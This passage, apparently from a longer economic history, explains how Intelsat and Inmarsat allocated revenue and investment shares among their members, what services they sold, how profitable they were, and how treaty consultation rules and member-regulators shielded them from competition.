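3. Repayment of capital to the Signatories, in line with the amortization recorded in the accounts.
4. Sums due to Signatories that had left.
5. Compensation for use of capital, which was the members' return on their investment.

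Intelsat divided the third and fifth items among the Signatories by investment share. The third gave members their money back as the satellites wore out. An ordinary company usually keeps that money to pay for replacements, but Intelsat called on members for new capital when it needed the next satellite.

A member that left was entitled to the book value of its share, but Intelsat normally paid this out over about the same period in which the remaining members recovered their own capital. This discouraged a rush to leave, since a member usually did not get its money back any sooner by leaving than by staying.

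Compensation came last, so members received whatever revenue was left. If revenue did not cover the running costs, the Board could use operating funds, arrange an overdraft, raise a loan or call on the Signatories for more capital. Members therefore carried the main risk of a bad year, first losing their return and then, if necessary, contributing more capital.

Charges, capital calls, repayments and returns all passed between the same parties, so Intelsat had to keep transfers to a minimum when settling accounts. It also had to avoid holding more cash than its operating funds required.

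### An example

This example uses invented numbers. Member A has a 10 per cent investment share and accounts for 10 per cent of the system's use. In the example, only members use the system for now.

The Board calls for $200 million to build new satellites. A pays $20 million, and a member with the minimum share pays $100,000.

Over the year Intelsat earns $300 million in charges, of which A pays $30 million. Running costs take 30 per cent of the total, the proportion that Pelton's mid-1980s chapter *INTELSAT* gives for the real organization. The members have an average of $900 million of capital in use, and the Board has set the return at 10 per cent, so they are due $90 million in compensation.

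| Use of the revenue | Total ($ million) | Paid to A ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 90 | – |
| Operating funds | 10 | – |
| Repayment of capital | 100 | 10 |
| Sums due to a former member | 10 | – |
| Compensation for use of capital | 90 | 9 |
| **Total** | **300** | **19** |

A has paid $30 million as a customer and received $19 million as an investor. The $11 million difference is a tenth of the $110 million in the three rows from which members receive nothing. If Intelsat settles the capital call at the same time, A makes one net payment of $31 million.

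By the following 1 March, A accounts for 12 per cent of total use. Intelsat's assets originally cost $1,600 million. It has written off $500 million of that and owes $100 million, so the valuation is $1,000 million. A pays $20 million for the extra 2 per cent. Two other members, whose shares have each fallen by one percentage point, receive $10 million each. A will pay $24 million of the next $200 million call for capital and will receive 12 per cent of repayments and compensation.

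If revenue had been only $270 million, the first four items would still have taken $210 million, leaving the members $60 million in compensation instead of $90 million. A would have received $6 million of that. The unpaid $30 million would have raised the valuation to $1,030 million, so A would have paid $20.6 million for its extra 2 per cent. The extra $600,000 would have gone to the two sellers, who had owned that part of the business while the return went unpaid.

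### Why this resembled a cooperative

The Board had to include an allowance for the risks of investing in Intelsat when it set the rate of return, and the resulting rate had to be "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets". Intelsat then set its charges to cover its running costs, operating funds, amortization and this return. Its rules did not provide for any further profit, whereas a profit-maximizing firm would charge as much as its customers will pay and keep the surplus.

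The members also had little to gain from overcharging one another. If the Board in the example doubled the return to 20 per cent, compensation would rise to $180 million and revenue would have to rise to $390 million. A would pay $39 million in charges and receive $28 million, so its net cost would still be $11 million. As long as a member's share of ownership equalled its share of use, a higher return raised its charges and its receipts by the same amount.

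The rate of return mattered when a member's share of use differed from its share of ownership. Before the reset on 1 March, A already accounted for 12 per cent of use but owned only 10 per cent, so it was using some of the other members' capital and paying them a return on it. Until the next reset, a high rate favoured members whose traffic was shrinking over those whose traffic was growing, and a low rate did the opposite.

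Outside customers gave all the members a reason to prefer a higher rate of return. If non-members accounted for a tenth of total use in the example, they would pay $30 million of the $300 million, and A's net cost would fall from $11 million to $8 million. Doubling the return would then reduce it to $7.1 million. The gain is small because most customers were also owners. An organization with the same rules that sold mainly to outsiders would have a much stronger incentive to set a high return.

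Pelton called Intelsat a "nonprofit cooperative" that ran on a commercial basis, by which he meant that members had to pay for the service they received. He was defending Intelsat against critics who called it a monopoly, but its rules support his description. The Board decided how much the return should allow for risk, and according to COMSAT it was aiming in 1993 for 16 to 18 per cent before tax, so the return was not necessarily low.

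Charges and returns also offset each other only for the Signatory itself. A telephone company that resold capacity could pass the charges on to its customers and keep the compensation. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission limited this by taking COMSAT's net revenue from Intelsat into account when it regulated the company's prices. Elsewhere, whether a Signatory could do this depended on national rules, and the Signatory was often also the regulator.

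### One price for each type of use

Under Article V of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the rate for each type of use had to be the same for all applicants for capacity, members and non-members alike. When Pelton wrote, Intelsat had 110 members but served 170 countries and territories, so dozens of non-members bought service on the same terms as the owners without investing anything. They had no vote, no return on capital and none of a member's rights to inventions.

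Customers could pay different amounts for a circuit despite equal rates, because the Board decided what counted as a separate type of use and could price each type differently. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the price of a given service was the same everywhere in the world, but customers who bought more, or for longer periods, generally paid lower rates. Television companies could choose between peak and off-peak rates for occasional use, or lease capacity for one to seven years.

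The rule therefore did more to prevent discrimination by country or route than discrimination by size. A satellite costs about the same to build and launch whether it is full or half empty, so each circuit costs less on a busy route. With one worldwide price, revenue from North Atlantic traffic helped pay for circuits to small islands. This benefited countries with few calls, but it later left the busiest routes vulnerable to competitors that did not have to serve the others.

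A country or group of countries could ask Intelsat to provide a separate satellite for its own purposes. Intelsat could pay for it out of common funds only if every Signatory agreed, so even a single small investor could block the funding. Otherwise, those who wanted the satellite had to finance and own it themselves, and pay Intelsat's direct costs and a reasonable part of its overheads.

The equal price also applied only to Signatories, and it had little effect on the price of a telephone call. Most users bought capacity from the Signatory in their own country, which added the cost of earth stations and landlines, plus any margin it chose or its regulator allowed. Pelton estimated that Intelsat's charge was typically 8 per cent or less of what the final customer paid for a complete international circuit. On that estimate, if Intelsat had halved its charges and every Signatory had passed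 on the full saving, the customer's bill would have dropped by 4 per cent at most.

### Inmarsat's rules

Inmarsat's founders copied most of this system. The *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) has the same minimum share, book valuation when shares change, and formula for the return. It also restricts loans to exceptional circumstances and counts them toward the capital ceiling. But it gives the Council more discretion.

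| | Intelsat | Inmarsat |
|---|---|---|
| Use that determined the yearly shares | Previous six months | Previous year |
| Original capital ceiling | $500 million | $200 million |
| Who could raise it | The Signatories, on the Board's proposal; the Board alone by up to 10 per cent | The Council |
| Order of payments | Fixed | The same, unless the Council decided otherwise |
| Rates for non-members | Same as for members | Could differ |
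| Sanctions for unpaid charges | After three months | After four months |

Inmarsat first had to decide which country was using the system when a ship made a call. At Intelsat this was usually clear, because both ends of a circuit were on some country's territory. COMSAT, for example, leased telephone capacity to American carriers in "half-circuits", each of which linked an earth station with a satellite. A ship, however, might belong to a Greek owner, fly another country's flag and call London from the Indian Ocean. Inmarsat divided each call into two equal parts. It attributed the ship's part to the country under whose authority the ship operated, and the land part to the country where the call began or ended.

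This could require a large investment from a country with a big merchant fleet but few calls of its own, such as one where many foreign owners registered ships. A Signatory whose ship part was more than 20 times its land part could ask Inmarsat to count only twice the land part, or to give it a share of 0.1 per cent if that was higher. A Signatory with $42 million of ship use and $2 million of land use would then count as having used $4 million instead of $44 million.

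Inmarsat also limited sudden changes in shares. One reset could not raise a share by more than half its initial size, or cut it by more than half its current size. The Council offered any leftover shares to members that wanted more, then divided the rest among all members. An Intelsat member could only resist an increase, but an Inmarsat Signatory could ask for a smaller share than its use implied, even one below what it already held, if others volunteered to take up the whole reduction.

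Inmarsat had no record of use at first, so the shares listed in 1976 applied until two to three years after service began in all three ocean regions. Members' capital could also pay running costs until revenue came in. If calls for capital in any one year of this period exceeded half the capital ceiling, the Council had to consider letting members pay the excess in instalments, if necessary by borrowing temporarily. Intelsat's 1971 agreement had no such provision, but by then it had been earning money from its satellites for six years.

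Inmarsat differed most from Intelsat on price. The Inmarsat convention, as the United Nations published it, required equal rates for each type of use among Signatories. The Council could set a different rate for other authorized users, as long as they all paid the same one. It could not discriminate between ships by nationality in setting conditions of access, but a telephone company outside the organization could pay more for the same service than one inside it. Unlike Intelsat, Inmarsat could therefore offer cheaper service as a reason to join.

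The lifesaving purpose also affected spending. The Council, which represented the investors, could use its ordinary satellites for distress calls without approval. To add equipment mainly for distress, safety or position-finding, it needed approval from the Assembly, which represented the governments. The Assembly could act only on the Council's recommendation, so the governments could not order such equipment on their own.

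### Changes in the 1990s

Intelsat's 1971 rules assumed that each country had one telephone organization, which owned a share in Intelsat because it used the satellites. During the 1980s and 1990s, some governments licensed competitors. In Britain, for example, both British Telecom International and Mercury used Intelsat. GAO found that by 1996 more than 70 countries let users buy directly from Intelsat, though some limited this to companies they had chosen. In the United States, COMSAT remained the only direct buyer.

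If a direct buyer did not pay Intelsat, the Signatory that had authorized it was liable for the charges, even if the buyer was a competitor. In March 1993, Intelsat's managers proposed in *Signatory Liability* (INTELSAT, 1993) to let Signatories choose to give up this liability. In return, Intelsat would check users' credit and act more strictly against those who paid late. It could already refuse their requests for new service. Under the proposal, it would do so automatically 30 days after a bill fell due, and could suspend all of a user's service after 150 days.

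Members also loosened the link between ownership and use. In Singapore in April 1995, the Signatories approved two changes to the rules on investment shares, which took effect in autumn 1996. Under the amended articles, printed by República de Colombia, any Signatory could ask for a smaller share, even one below what it already held, if others would take the difference. No Signatory could own a share of Intelsat more than one and a half times its share of use, so one that accounted for 4 per cent of use could own up to 6 per cent.

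The first change made it easier for a member to stop investing while it kept using the satellites. The second let investors who wanted larger shares make up the difference, but kept anyone from becoming mainly an owner rather than a user. Read literally, the second change conflicted with the minimum share of 0.05 per cent, because a member that made less than a thirtieth of one per cent of all use could not own that much without exceeding the new limit. The drafters presumably did not mean to expel the smallest members.

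Inmarsat changed its measure of use as it expanded beyond ships. An amendment that took effect in 1989 added aircraft. The *Amendments to the Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* extended the rule to mobile terminals on land, so the country that authorized a truck's terminal received credit for the truck's half of each call. That change did not take effect until 1997.

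Intelsat's members approved a more far-reaching amendment in Washington in April 1996. It allowed the Board to let other bodies designated by a Signatory or a government hold investment shares, on terms the Board would set. A country with several telephone companies could then have had several investors. The amendment also let the Meeting of Signatories change the 0.05 per cent minimum when the Board recommended it. The members still had to formally accept these changes. Επίσημη Εφημερίδα της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας, the Cypriot official gazette, published that country's ratification only in June 1998.

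## What did they sell, and how profitable were they?

Intelsat mainly sold telephone circuits, but it also relayed television and leased satellite capacity for domestic networks. Inmarsat sold calls and data links to ships, and later to aircraft and vehicles. Both organizations sold mostly to their own Signatories, which resold the service at a markup. Intelsat earned a high return, though its members set the target return and most of them faced little competition at home.

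### Intelsat's products

Intelsat's main product was the full-time circuit, a two-way channel between two earth stations. Customers rented these circuits around the clock and could use them for calls, telex or data. The circuits brought in most of Intelsat's $519.0 million in revenue in 1987, according to Johnson's 1988 RAND Corporation study for the US State Department, *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*.

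| Service, 1987 | Revenue ($ million) | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time voice and data circuits | 427.1 | 82.3 |
| Occasional television | 24.8 | 4.8 |
| Domestic leases | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| International television leases | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Other | 28.5 | 5.5 |

Under a domestic lease, a country rented all or part of a transponder, the unit on a satellite that receives signals in one band of frequencies and sends them back to Earth. The country could then connect its own towns without laying cables or buying a satellite. Almost 30 countries used Intelsat for domestic service in 1994, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996).

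Companies with offices abroad bought private networks. They could put an antenna on their own premises instead of paying for a landline to a distant earth station, and by 1992 some of these antennas were only 1.8 metres across. Intelsat also rented capacity to its main rivals, the owners of undersea cables, when a cable failed. This brought in 3.1 per cent of its revenue in 1994. Pelton ran a programme called Project SHARE that offered free capacity for health and education.

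Telephone service became less dominant in the 1990s. OECD figures show that the public telephone network's share of revenue fell from 60.0 per cent in 1992 to 51.9 per cent in 1994, while the share from transponder leases rose from 25.9 to 34.9 per cent. The real shift away from telephone calls was probably smaller, because customers could use leased transponders for calls too.

### Inmarsat's products

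More than 34,000 mobile terminals were using Inmarsat's satellites by early 1994, according to COMSAT, which sold the service in the United States. Customers at sea included cargo ships, cruise lines, fishing fleets, oil companies and yacht owners. They bought telephone, fax, telex and data links, and COMSAT added services such as electronic mail, news summaries and messages to a whole fleet at once. Distress calls had priority over ordinary traffic.

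COMSAT began selling data links for airline cockpits in 1990 and telephone service for aircraft in 1991. About 300 aircraft had the equipment by early 1994, half for voice and half for data. Digital services introduced in 1992 used less satellite capacity per call and lowered the cost for customers on ships and on land. Ships still accounted for 70 per cent of Inmarsat's business in 1996, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). At that time no other company offered mobile satellite service worldwide.

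### Permitted uses

Intelsat's 1971 treaty made international public telecommunications its main purpose and required it to provide them "on a commercial basis" to all areas of the world. Intelsat could serve ordinary domestic networks only if doing so did not impair its main purpose.

The treaty had a separate category, "specialized services", for services such as navigation, weather observation and direct broadcasting to the public. Intelsat could provide these on request if public service did not suffer, but not for military purposes. Nor could it supply separate satellites for specialized military services. The ban did not cover ordinary public services, so an army could rent a telephone circuit like any other customer. In *Lost in Space* (1990), the economists Hahn and Kroszner described the US military as a large user of international commercial satellites.

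Inmarsat's rule looked stricter because it required the whole organization to act exclusively for peaceful purposes. But the convention did not define "peaceful purposes", and in practice the rule did not keep naval vessels off the system. COMSAT openly listed US Navy ships among its Inmarsat customers in 1993. The rule left open what those vessels could use the service for, especially in wartime.

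### Selling through the members

Signatories historically accounted for more than 90 per cent of Intelsat's use. On a call from the United States to France, the caller paid a carrier such as AT&T, the carrier paid COMSAT for its half of the satellite circuit, and COMSAT paid Intelsat. The French telephone administration, which was both carrier and Signatory, paid Intelsat directly for the other half.

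COMSAT alone could sell Intelsat capacity in the United States. It was still unclear whether COMSAT could legally sell to anyone except carriers when the Federal Communications Commission considered the question (FCC 1966). By 1993 COMSAT also sold to broadcasters and multinational companies, but it earned most from AT&T, MCI and Sprint. It gave large discounts for long-term commitments, which by then covered more than 95.5 per cent of eligible voice half-circuits.

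COMSAT and its customers disagreed about how much COMSAT added to Intelsat's prices. The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), the order that let US customers buy directly from Intelsat, estimated that they would pay 10 to 71 per cent less than COMSAT's listed rates. At those rates, COMSAT charged between $1.11 and $3.45 for each dollar that Intelsat charged. Few customers may have paid the highest markup, since most voice circuits were on discounted contracts.

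The three big carriers, as the Satellite Users Coalition, put the average markup on voice service at more than 100 per cent. They also complained that in 1995 COMSAT had raised the monthly price of one short-term business circuit from $9,620 to $59,245 to push customers into long contracts. COMSAT replied that Intelsat had raised its own rates for that service, that the service had new features, and that the FCC had let the new prices take effect.

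COMSAT also argued that the gap was not a markup, because Intelsat's charges did not include COMSAT's own costs. The FCC order let COMSAT add 5.58 per cent to direct buyers' bills to cover its expenses as the US Signatory, which gives a rough idea of one of these costs. This surcharge was about half of the smallest markup. COMSAT had other expenses, such as marketing and research, but the carriers argued that it provided no facilities when they used their own earth stations.

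The price rose again when carriers resold the circuits. The OECD found that US retail prices were three times what carriers paid COMSAT. In Europe, telephone companies bought circuits for less than $400 a month and sold them for more than $6,000. Satellite capacity made up less than a tenth of the total cost of service, so much of that difference covered earth stations and landlines. If a circuit cost close to $400, the total cost was at least about $4,000, which would explain most of the retail price.

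In 1984 the FCC had concluded that the direct-access proposals then before it would save callers little (FCC, 1998). In the 1999 order, however, it expected direct access to lower prices and increase competition, and noted that 94 other member countries already allowed it. COMSAT replied that only six of them had the unrestricted kind its customers wanted. WorldCom (2002), a large customer with an interest in lower prices, complained that even after the order took effect, COMSAT kept US prices well above the world price and direct access was hard to get in practice.

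COMSAT argued more convincingly that callers had little at stake. It calculated that its charges made up less than 1.5 per cent of the cost of an international call, and the carriers had not promised to pass on any saving. The dispute was therefore mainly about which companies would keep the money.

### How Intelsat planned new satellites

Because Intelsat sold wholesale, it had a precise record of the circuits each country rented but little direct contact with the people who made the calls. It also had no control over retail prices, which affected how many calls people made. Growth in full-time circuits fell from about 25 per cent in 1980 to 7 per cent in 1987. Johnson listed a slowdown in retail price cuts among the likely reasons, along with cables, direct dialling, more efficient use of each circuit, and the larger size of the system.

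Intelsat relied heavily on its members to forecast demand. Each year they met at a Global Traffic Meeting and estimated how much capacity they would need. Johnson found these estimates "quite inaccurate", with a strong tendency to be too high. Intelsat's Director General therefore made separate forecasts, which put satellite use at 74 per cent of the members' estimate for the end of 1993 and 68 per cent for 2000.

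Hahn and Kroszner argued that members had little reason to be careful about how much capacity they requested, because everyone shared the cost of any excess. If a country with 2 per cent of the system's use asked for $50 million worth of capacity that it never needed, it would pay about $1 million and the other members would pay the rest. If it asked for too little, it might have to turn callers away. Hahn and Kroszner also blamed satellite manufacturers, which pressed their governments to support high forecasts.

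Intelsat estimated that about two thirds of its capacity was in use around 1990. An earlier OECD study cited by Hahn and Kroszner put the figure at half. Some spare capacity was unavoidable, because a new satellite took three to five years to build and launch and its owner had to choose the mix of services in advance. Spare capacity was also useful when a cable broke or a broadcaster needed a link at short notice. But the members' forecasts were also often too high, and these reasons do not explain why.

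Intelsat depended heavily on one customer, AT&T. AT&T rented about 20 per cent of Intelsat's half-circuits, and its foreign partners needed another 20 per cent to complete the same links. Together these half-circuits brought in about 32 per cent of Intelsat's revenue. AT&T also owned parts of the undersea cables, so it could use those instead. In the late 1980s COMSAT negotiated an agreement with AT&T on how AT&T would divide its traffic between the cables and Intelsat. This contract between a Signatory and its customer affected Intelsat's worldwide income.

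Forecasts did not always account for such competition. In 1988 COMSAT asked the FCC for permission to invest in a new generation of satellites, Intelsat VII. Johnson found nothing in the application about how rival cables and satellites had affected its traffic projections.

Large customers could also influence satellite design. In the mid-1960s NASA needed links to the ships that tracked its crewed spacecraft. Early Bird could not provide them without leaving commercial service, so NASA offered to pay for a slightly improved satellite, Intelsat II. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative on Intelsat's governing committee, objected that this would delay the much larger Intelsat III, which many European countries could use. After what Pelton remembers as a heated discussion, the committee agreed to build Intelsat II first. The decision gave NASA its service but delayed countries that were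 waiting to join the network.

Broadcasters and businesses had less influence because they had no seats on the Board. In 1994 PanAmSat, a private American rival, earned 61 per cent of its revenue from broadcasting and 35 per cent from business networks, while Intelsat still earned more than half of its revenue from public telephone service. Part of the difference came from US rules that kept private satellite companies out of most telephone traffic. But Hahn and Kroszner noted that specially designed business services had long been available within the United States and were only beginning to appear internationally. Intelsat did develop new products to meet competition in television and some business services.

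### Traffic, prices and revenue

Intelsat's traffic grew greatly while its prices fell. The table combines Pelton's figures on early prices and traffic, Hahn and Kroszner's on later capacity and average return, and figures from the other sources already mentioned. Intelsat published the figures for 2000 when it became a private company.

| Date | Circuits | Yearly price of a circuit | Revenue | Return or profit |
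|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 240 available | $64,000 | – | – |
| 1968–70 | 5,000 available (1970) | $32,000 | – | – |
| 1982–83 | More than 25,000 in use | About $10,000 | – | – |
| 1987–90 | More than 100,000 available (1990) | – | $519 million (1987) | Average return above 14 per cent a year, about 1975–90 |
| 1993–96 | – | Under $4,800 or under $9,600 | – | Target return of 16–18 per cent before tax (1993) |
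| 2000 | – | – | $1.1 billion | Net income of $504 million |

At the listed price, all 240 of Early Bird's circuits would have earned about $15 million a year. The 25,000 circuits in use in 1982 would have earned $250 million at less than a sixth of the price. After inflation, Pelton calculates, a circuit in 1983 cost about 6 per cent of what it had cost in 1965. (Hahn and Kroszner give Early Bird's capacity as 150 circuits, which would make the growth in capacity even larger.)

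It is less clear whether prices kept falling after that. OECD does not specify whether its price of under $400 a month was for a full circuit or a half-circuit. If it was for a full circuit, the price had halved since the early 1980s, to less than $4,800 a year. If it was for a half-circuit, a full circuit cost less than $9,600 a year, about the same as in 1983. The second reading seems more likely, because Intelsat normally charged each country for its own half. Even a constant price would have been a reduction after inflation.

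Johnson expected competition to put Intelsat under financial stress, especially after 1992. In one of his scenarios, revenue in 1995 was about 17 per cent lower than Intelsat had forecast. Intelsat lost telephone traffic to cables, but its transponder leases grew, and its total revenue more than doubled between 1987 and 2000, growing about 6 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

Inmarsat's growth is easier to trace than its profits. It began by leasing satellites, but by 1996 it operated eight, four of them spares, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). The US investment share grew from an initial 17 per cent to 23 per cent. The number of terminals also grew, but we can't tell from that how much Inmarsat earned on each, and GAO noted that price and cost data for satellite services were not generally available or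 readily usable.

Inmarsat's satellite costs give some idea of how much income it needed. FCC (1996) put the cost of one third-generation satellite at $192.8 million, almost as much as the organization's original capital ceiling. The spacecraft cost $61.9 million and the launch $62.8 million. Much of the rest went to performance payments to the manufacturer, interest on lease financing, and insurance. COMSAT's share of the total was $44.3 million.

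### Where the profit came from

Intelsat set its charges to reach a chosen return, so better management would lower its prices rather than raise its profit. A return of 14 per cent therefore mostly reflects what the Board decided to charge and whether customers paid it. The fall in prices is better evidence of efficiency.

Intelsat's management deserves only part of the credit for that fall. Manufacturers built satellites with more power and wider frequency bands, and new digital methods let each satellite carry more calls. Intelsat adopted these advances quickly and bought its satellites through competitive bids. Its operating costs were also low. In 2000 its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were 86 per cent of revenue, though high margins of this kind are normal in a business that spends most of its money before it serves any customers. Net income, which accounts for those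 costs, was 46 per cent of revenue.

The members' return also looks less remarkable given the high interest rates for much of the period from 1975 to 1990. But the target was still 16 to 18 per cent in 1993, and the FCC put it at 14 to 18 per cent in 1999, when rates were much lower. The Satellite Users Coalition put it higher, at 17 to 21 per cent. By then members were earning a large premium over the cost of borrowing. Some of that premium compensated them for real risks, including launch failures and their unlimited liability for Intelsat's debts.

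Intelsat's tax exemption helped some members more than others. A private company that earned 17 per cent before tax and paid tax at 35 per cent would have 11 per cent left for its owners, while Intelsat could distribute the full 17 per cent. If Intelsat had paid 35 per cent on its income for 2000, it would have had about $328 million left instead of $504 million. COMSAT had to pay US tax on its own profits, so it gained little compared with a taxed rival, but a telephone ministry that paid no tax could keep its whole share of the profits.

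Captive customers probably did more to secure the return. Most Signatories had a monopoly on their country's international calls and could pass Intelsat's charges on to callers, who had no alternative. In the United States, where carriers owned cables and had reason to prefer them, the FCC at times restricted how AT&T and others divided their traffic between cables and satellites. Intelsat could therefore set prices to meet its target with some confidence that customers would keep buying.

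This also weakened the incentive to save money. Pelton recalls a colleague at COMSAT who joked about an invention called "Bust Us" that would make satellites ten times more efficient and let the company cut its rates tenfold. COMSAT's regulated profit depended on how much it had invested, so a cheaper system threatened its income. Pelton contrasts this with Intelsat, which had no such regulator and whose owners favoured new technology. But Intelsat also paid its members a percentage of the capital in use, so a Signatory that could pass its charges on to callers could profit more from an expensive system than from a cheap one.

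Public money reduced Intelsat's costs more than it raised its rate of return. NASA paid about $4 million for the three experimental Syncom satellites, and the US Defense Department supplied their ground stations. Hughes Aircraft had begun the design in 1959 with its own money, so it took some of the risk too. COMSAT had raised its first $200 million with a network of many low satellites in mind, but Syncom showed that a few high ones could do the job, which greatly reduced the capital the new business needed.

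Intelsat and Inmarsat paid for their launches, but governments had already financed the missile research behind the rockets. Without that research, the members would have had to invest much more or charge higher prices, and might not have started the business at all. No one can reliably estimate the size of this benefit, because the United States would have built most of the rockets anyway.

Gleason (1997), in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*, told the US Senate that when governments founded the two organizations, nobody expected them to be so successful. Governments had structured them to spread the financial risk. That risk is a fair defence of generous returns in the early years, when satellites often failed and demand was uncertain, but a weaker defence of the returns in the 1990s, when Intelsat had three decades of experience and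 a large established business.

Defenders also argued that Intelsat had duties an ordinary company could avoid. According to COMSAT, many Signatories thought the obligation to serve every country at equal prices made it harder for Intelsat to compete. If busy routes subsidized quiet ones, Intelsat was giving up some profit for a public purpose. Johnson accepted that developing countries with no alternative could lose if Intelsat cut its prices only where it had competitors.

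Hahn and Kroszner doubted that the subsidy existed. Several studies, including one that Intelsat had commissioned, had failed to find it. Intelsat's satellites worked best with large, expensive earth stations. These cost twice as much per circuit in developing countries as in rich countries, because they carried fewer calls there. A country that chose a small station instead had to pay a surcharge of 50 to 250 per cent on each circuit. Developing countries could therefore pay more for a complete connection even when the price of satellite capacity was the same for everyone. The surcharge had a technical reason, since a small antenna needs more of the satellite's power for the same call, but it fell mainly on countries with little traffic.

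Hahn and Kroszner estimated that competition would save US customers about $150 million a year. They also estimated that Intelsat's total revenue was about $500 million and that the US accounted for about a quarter of its use, which means Intelsat received only about $125 million a year from US use. Even free Intelsat circuits would therefore have saved US customers less than $150 million, so at least part of the saving had to come from COMSAT and the carriers. Pelton, who defends Intelsat's own record, also blames the companies that resold its service. Telephone ministries used Intelsat's price cuts to subsidize other services, and in many developing countries they kept international rates high because foreign callers paid in hard currency.

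## How were they protected from competition, and how did rivals get in?

In 1971 Intelsat's members agreed to consult one another before setting up or using a competing international system, but this duty could not legally stop a rival. The members' control over licences, earth stations and telephone networks in their own countries was a stronger barrier. No private company competed directly with Intelsat until 1988. Undersea fibre cables, many of them owned by Intelsat's own members, began to spread at about the same time and took more of its telephone traffic than any rival satellite did.

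### The duty to consult

The preamble to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* set the aim of a single global commercial system. But the treaty allowed other systems, and Article XIV set out what a member had to do before it built or used one. These requirements also applied when a private company in a member's territory planned a system.

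| Purpose of the separate system | Who gave an opinion | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public service | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public service | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm, direct links between members |
| Specialized services | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |
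| National security only | Nobody | The treaty did not apply |

Paragraph (d) of the article covered international public service, which was Intelsat's main business. A member planning new satellites for this service had to supply all relevant information and consult the Assembly through the Board. The Assembly considered whether the satellites would interfere with Intelsat's radio signals, cause "significant economic harm" to the global system, or make it harder for members to connect directly with one another through Intelsat.

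Intelsat's Assembly could only make recommendations, so a member could go ahead after an unfavourable finding. For American companies, however, US regulators made a favourable finding a condition of the licence, according to GAO. Hahn and Kroszner's statement that a competitor needed an approving vote from the members before it could begin service therefore overstates the treaty, but it was close to the truth for an American company. Inmarsat's convention contained a similar duty to consult, with an economic test for maritime communications but not for safety services.

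### What counted as significant harm

The treaty did not define significant economic harm. According to the FCC, the negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". In 1977 the Board adopted a procedure for judging harm, but it set no threshold. Applicants had to describe their planned services, coverage, users and traffic. Intelsat then compared its expected costs and charges with and without that traffic, and looked at the effect on its plans and its members' investment.

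In 1985 Intelsat's Director General proposed a stricter procedure, which would have included checking whether Intelsat could provide the service itself and considering a ceiling on the traffic it could lose. The Board discussed the proposal that June but did not adopt it. The United States opposed any fixed formula and wanted the members to keep judging each case separately.

The FCC worked out its own definition of significant harm that year, when it had to decide whether to license private rivals. It compared Intelsat's expected long-run return with what members could earn on investments of similar risk and what they could earn at no risk. Suppose members have $1,000 million invested, and these two rates are 14 and 8 per cent. If Intelsat can still pay them $140 million a year, it has suffered no harm. If it can pay between $80 million and $140 million, it has suffered harm, but not significant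 harm. The harm is significant only below $80 million, because investors could then do better with no risk.

By that standard, a rival could take a lot of business before anyone had grounds to object. Intelsat counted harm much sooner. For private systems, according to Hahn and Kroszner, it assumed that every circuit a rival planned to sell meant roughly one fewer for Intelsat. This ignored the possibility that lower prices or new services would attract new customers. Intelsat also added together the harm from successive rivals. By 1990 the total was near 10 per cent, and many members favoured closing the market at about that level.

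### Privileges

Article XV exempted Intelsat from national income tax and direct property tax in every member country, and from customs duties on its satellites and their parts. The United States, as host of the headquarters, also had to exempt foreign Signatories, but not COMSAT, from tax on their Intelsat income. Members had to grant immunity from lawsuits to Intelsat, its officers and the Signatories, on terms set out in separate agreements.

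Intelsat also had an advantage in obtaining positions in orbit. Satellites that use the same frequency must be spaced apart, so only about 120 to 180 could share one frequency in geostationary orbit, according to GAO. The International Telecommunication Union registered these positions, and the first applicant normally had the better claim. Intelsat applied through the US government, which forwarded its requests within a day or two. An American company had to wait for the FCC to review its application. The FCC took more than five years on average to license the first two private international systems, although it forwarded their requests before that process ended.

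By 1996 Intelsat held 31 orbital positions for its 24 satellites and had applied for 10 more. Its members shared these positions, as they shared the satellites, but no one else could use the empty ones. COMSAT blamed the FCC for the companies' delays, since the FCC could have forwarded their applications at any time. That is a fair point about the cause, but the companies were still at a disadvantage.

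Intelsat could also raise money more easily than its private competitors. It could call on its members for capital, and lenders expected governments to back it. Private competitors told GAO that they had trouble finding investors and paid considerably higher interest.

### Owners who were also regulators

A satellite company needs permission in the countries at both ends of a link to use radio frequencies, operate earth stations and, for ordinary calls, connect with the telephone network. In 71 per cent of Intelsat's member countries, according to FCC data that GAO cites, the Signatory was also the regulator that made these decisions. In another 14 per cent, the two were separate but related.

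Those Signatories owned part of Intelsat, and usually the earth stations that worked with it, so they lost money when a rival took Intelsat's traffic. Competitors told GAO that some countries licensed earth stations only if they used Intelsat's satellites. Others charged very high fees for the small antennas that private systems often used, refused connections to the telephone network, or withheld frequencies.

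Governments could have overruled their Signatories, but many left Intelsat's affairs to them. A White House analysis cites an estimate that 92 per cent of Parties had appointed their Signatory to represent them in the Assembly, which judged whether a new system would harm Intelsat. So most of the delegates who judged a competitor came from organizations that owned part of Intelsat.

In 1984, as American companies were applying for licences, Intelsat's members adopted a resolution against making any arrangements that might lead to the use of private systems. Hahn and Kroszner called this a boycott. A US licence was of little use without a partner abroad, so the resolution could seriously harm the applicants even though it was not binding.

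### Rivals that governments owned

Intelsat's first international rival, Intersputnik, operated outside its treaty. The Soviet Union founded it in November 1971 with Cuba, Mongolia and six Eastern European allies. It began with satellites in long, elliptical orbits and added geostationary ones in 1978. It mostly served countries that did not belong to Intelsat, so it took little of Intelsat's business. Algeria, an Intelsat member, went through the consultation when it wanted to use Intersputnik, and Intelsat found that it would lose little or no traffic.

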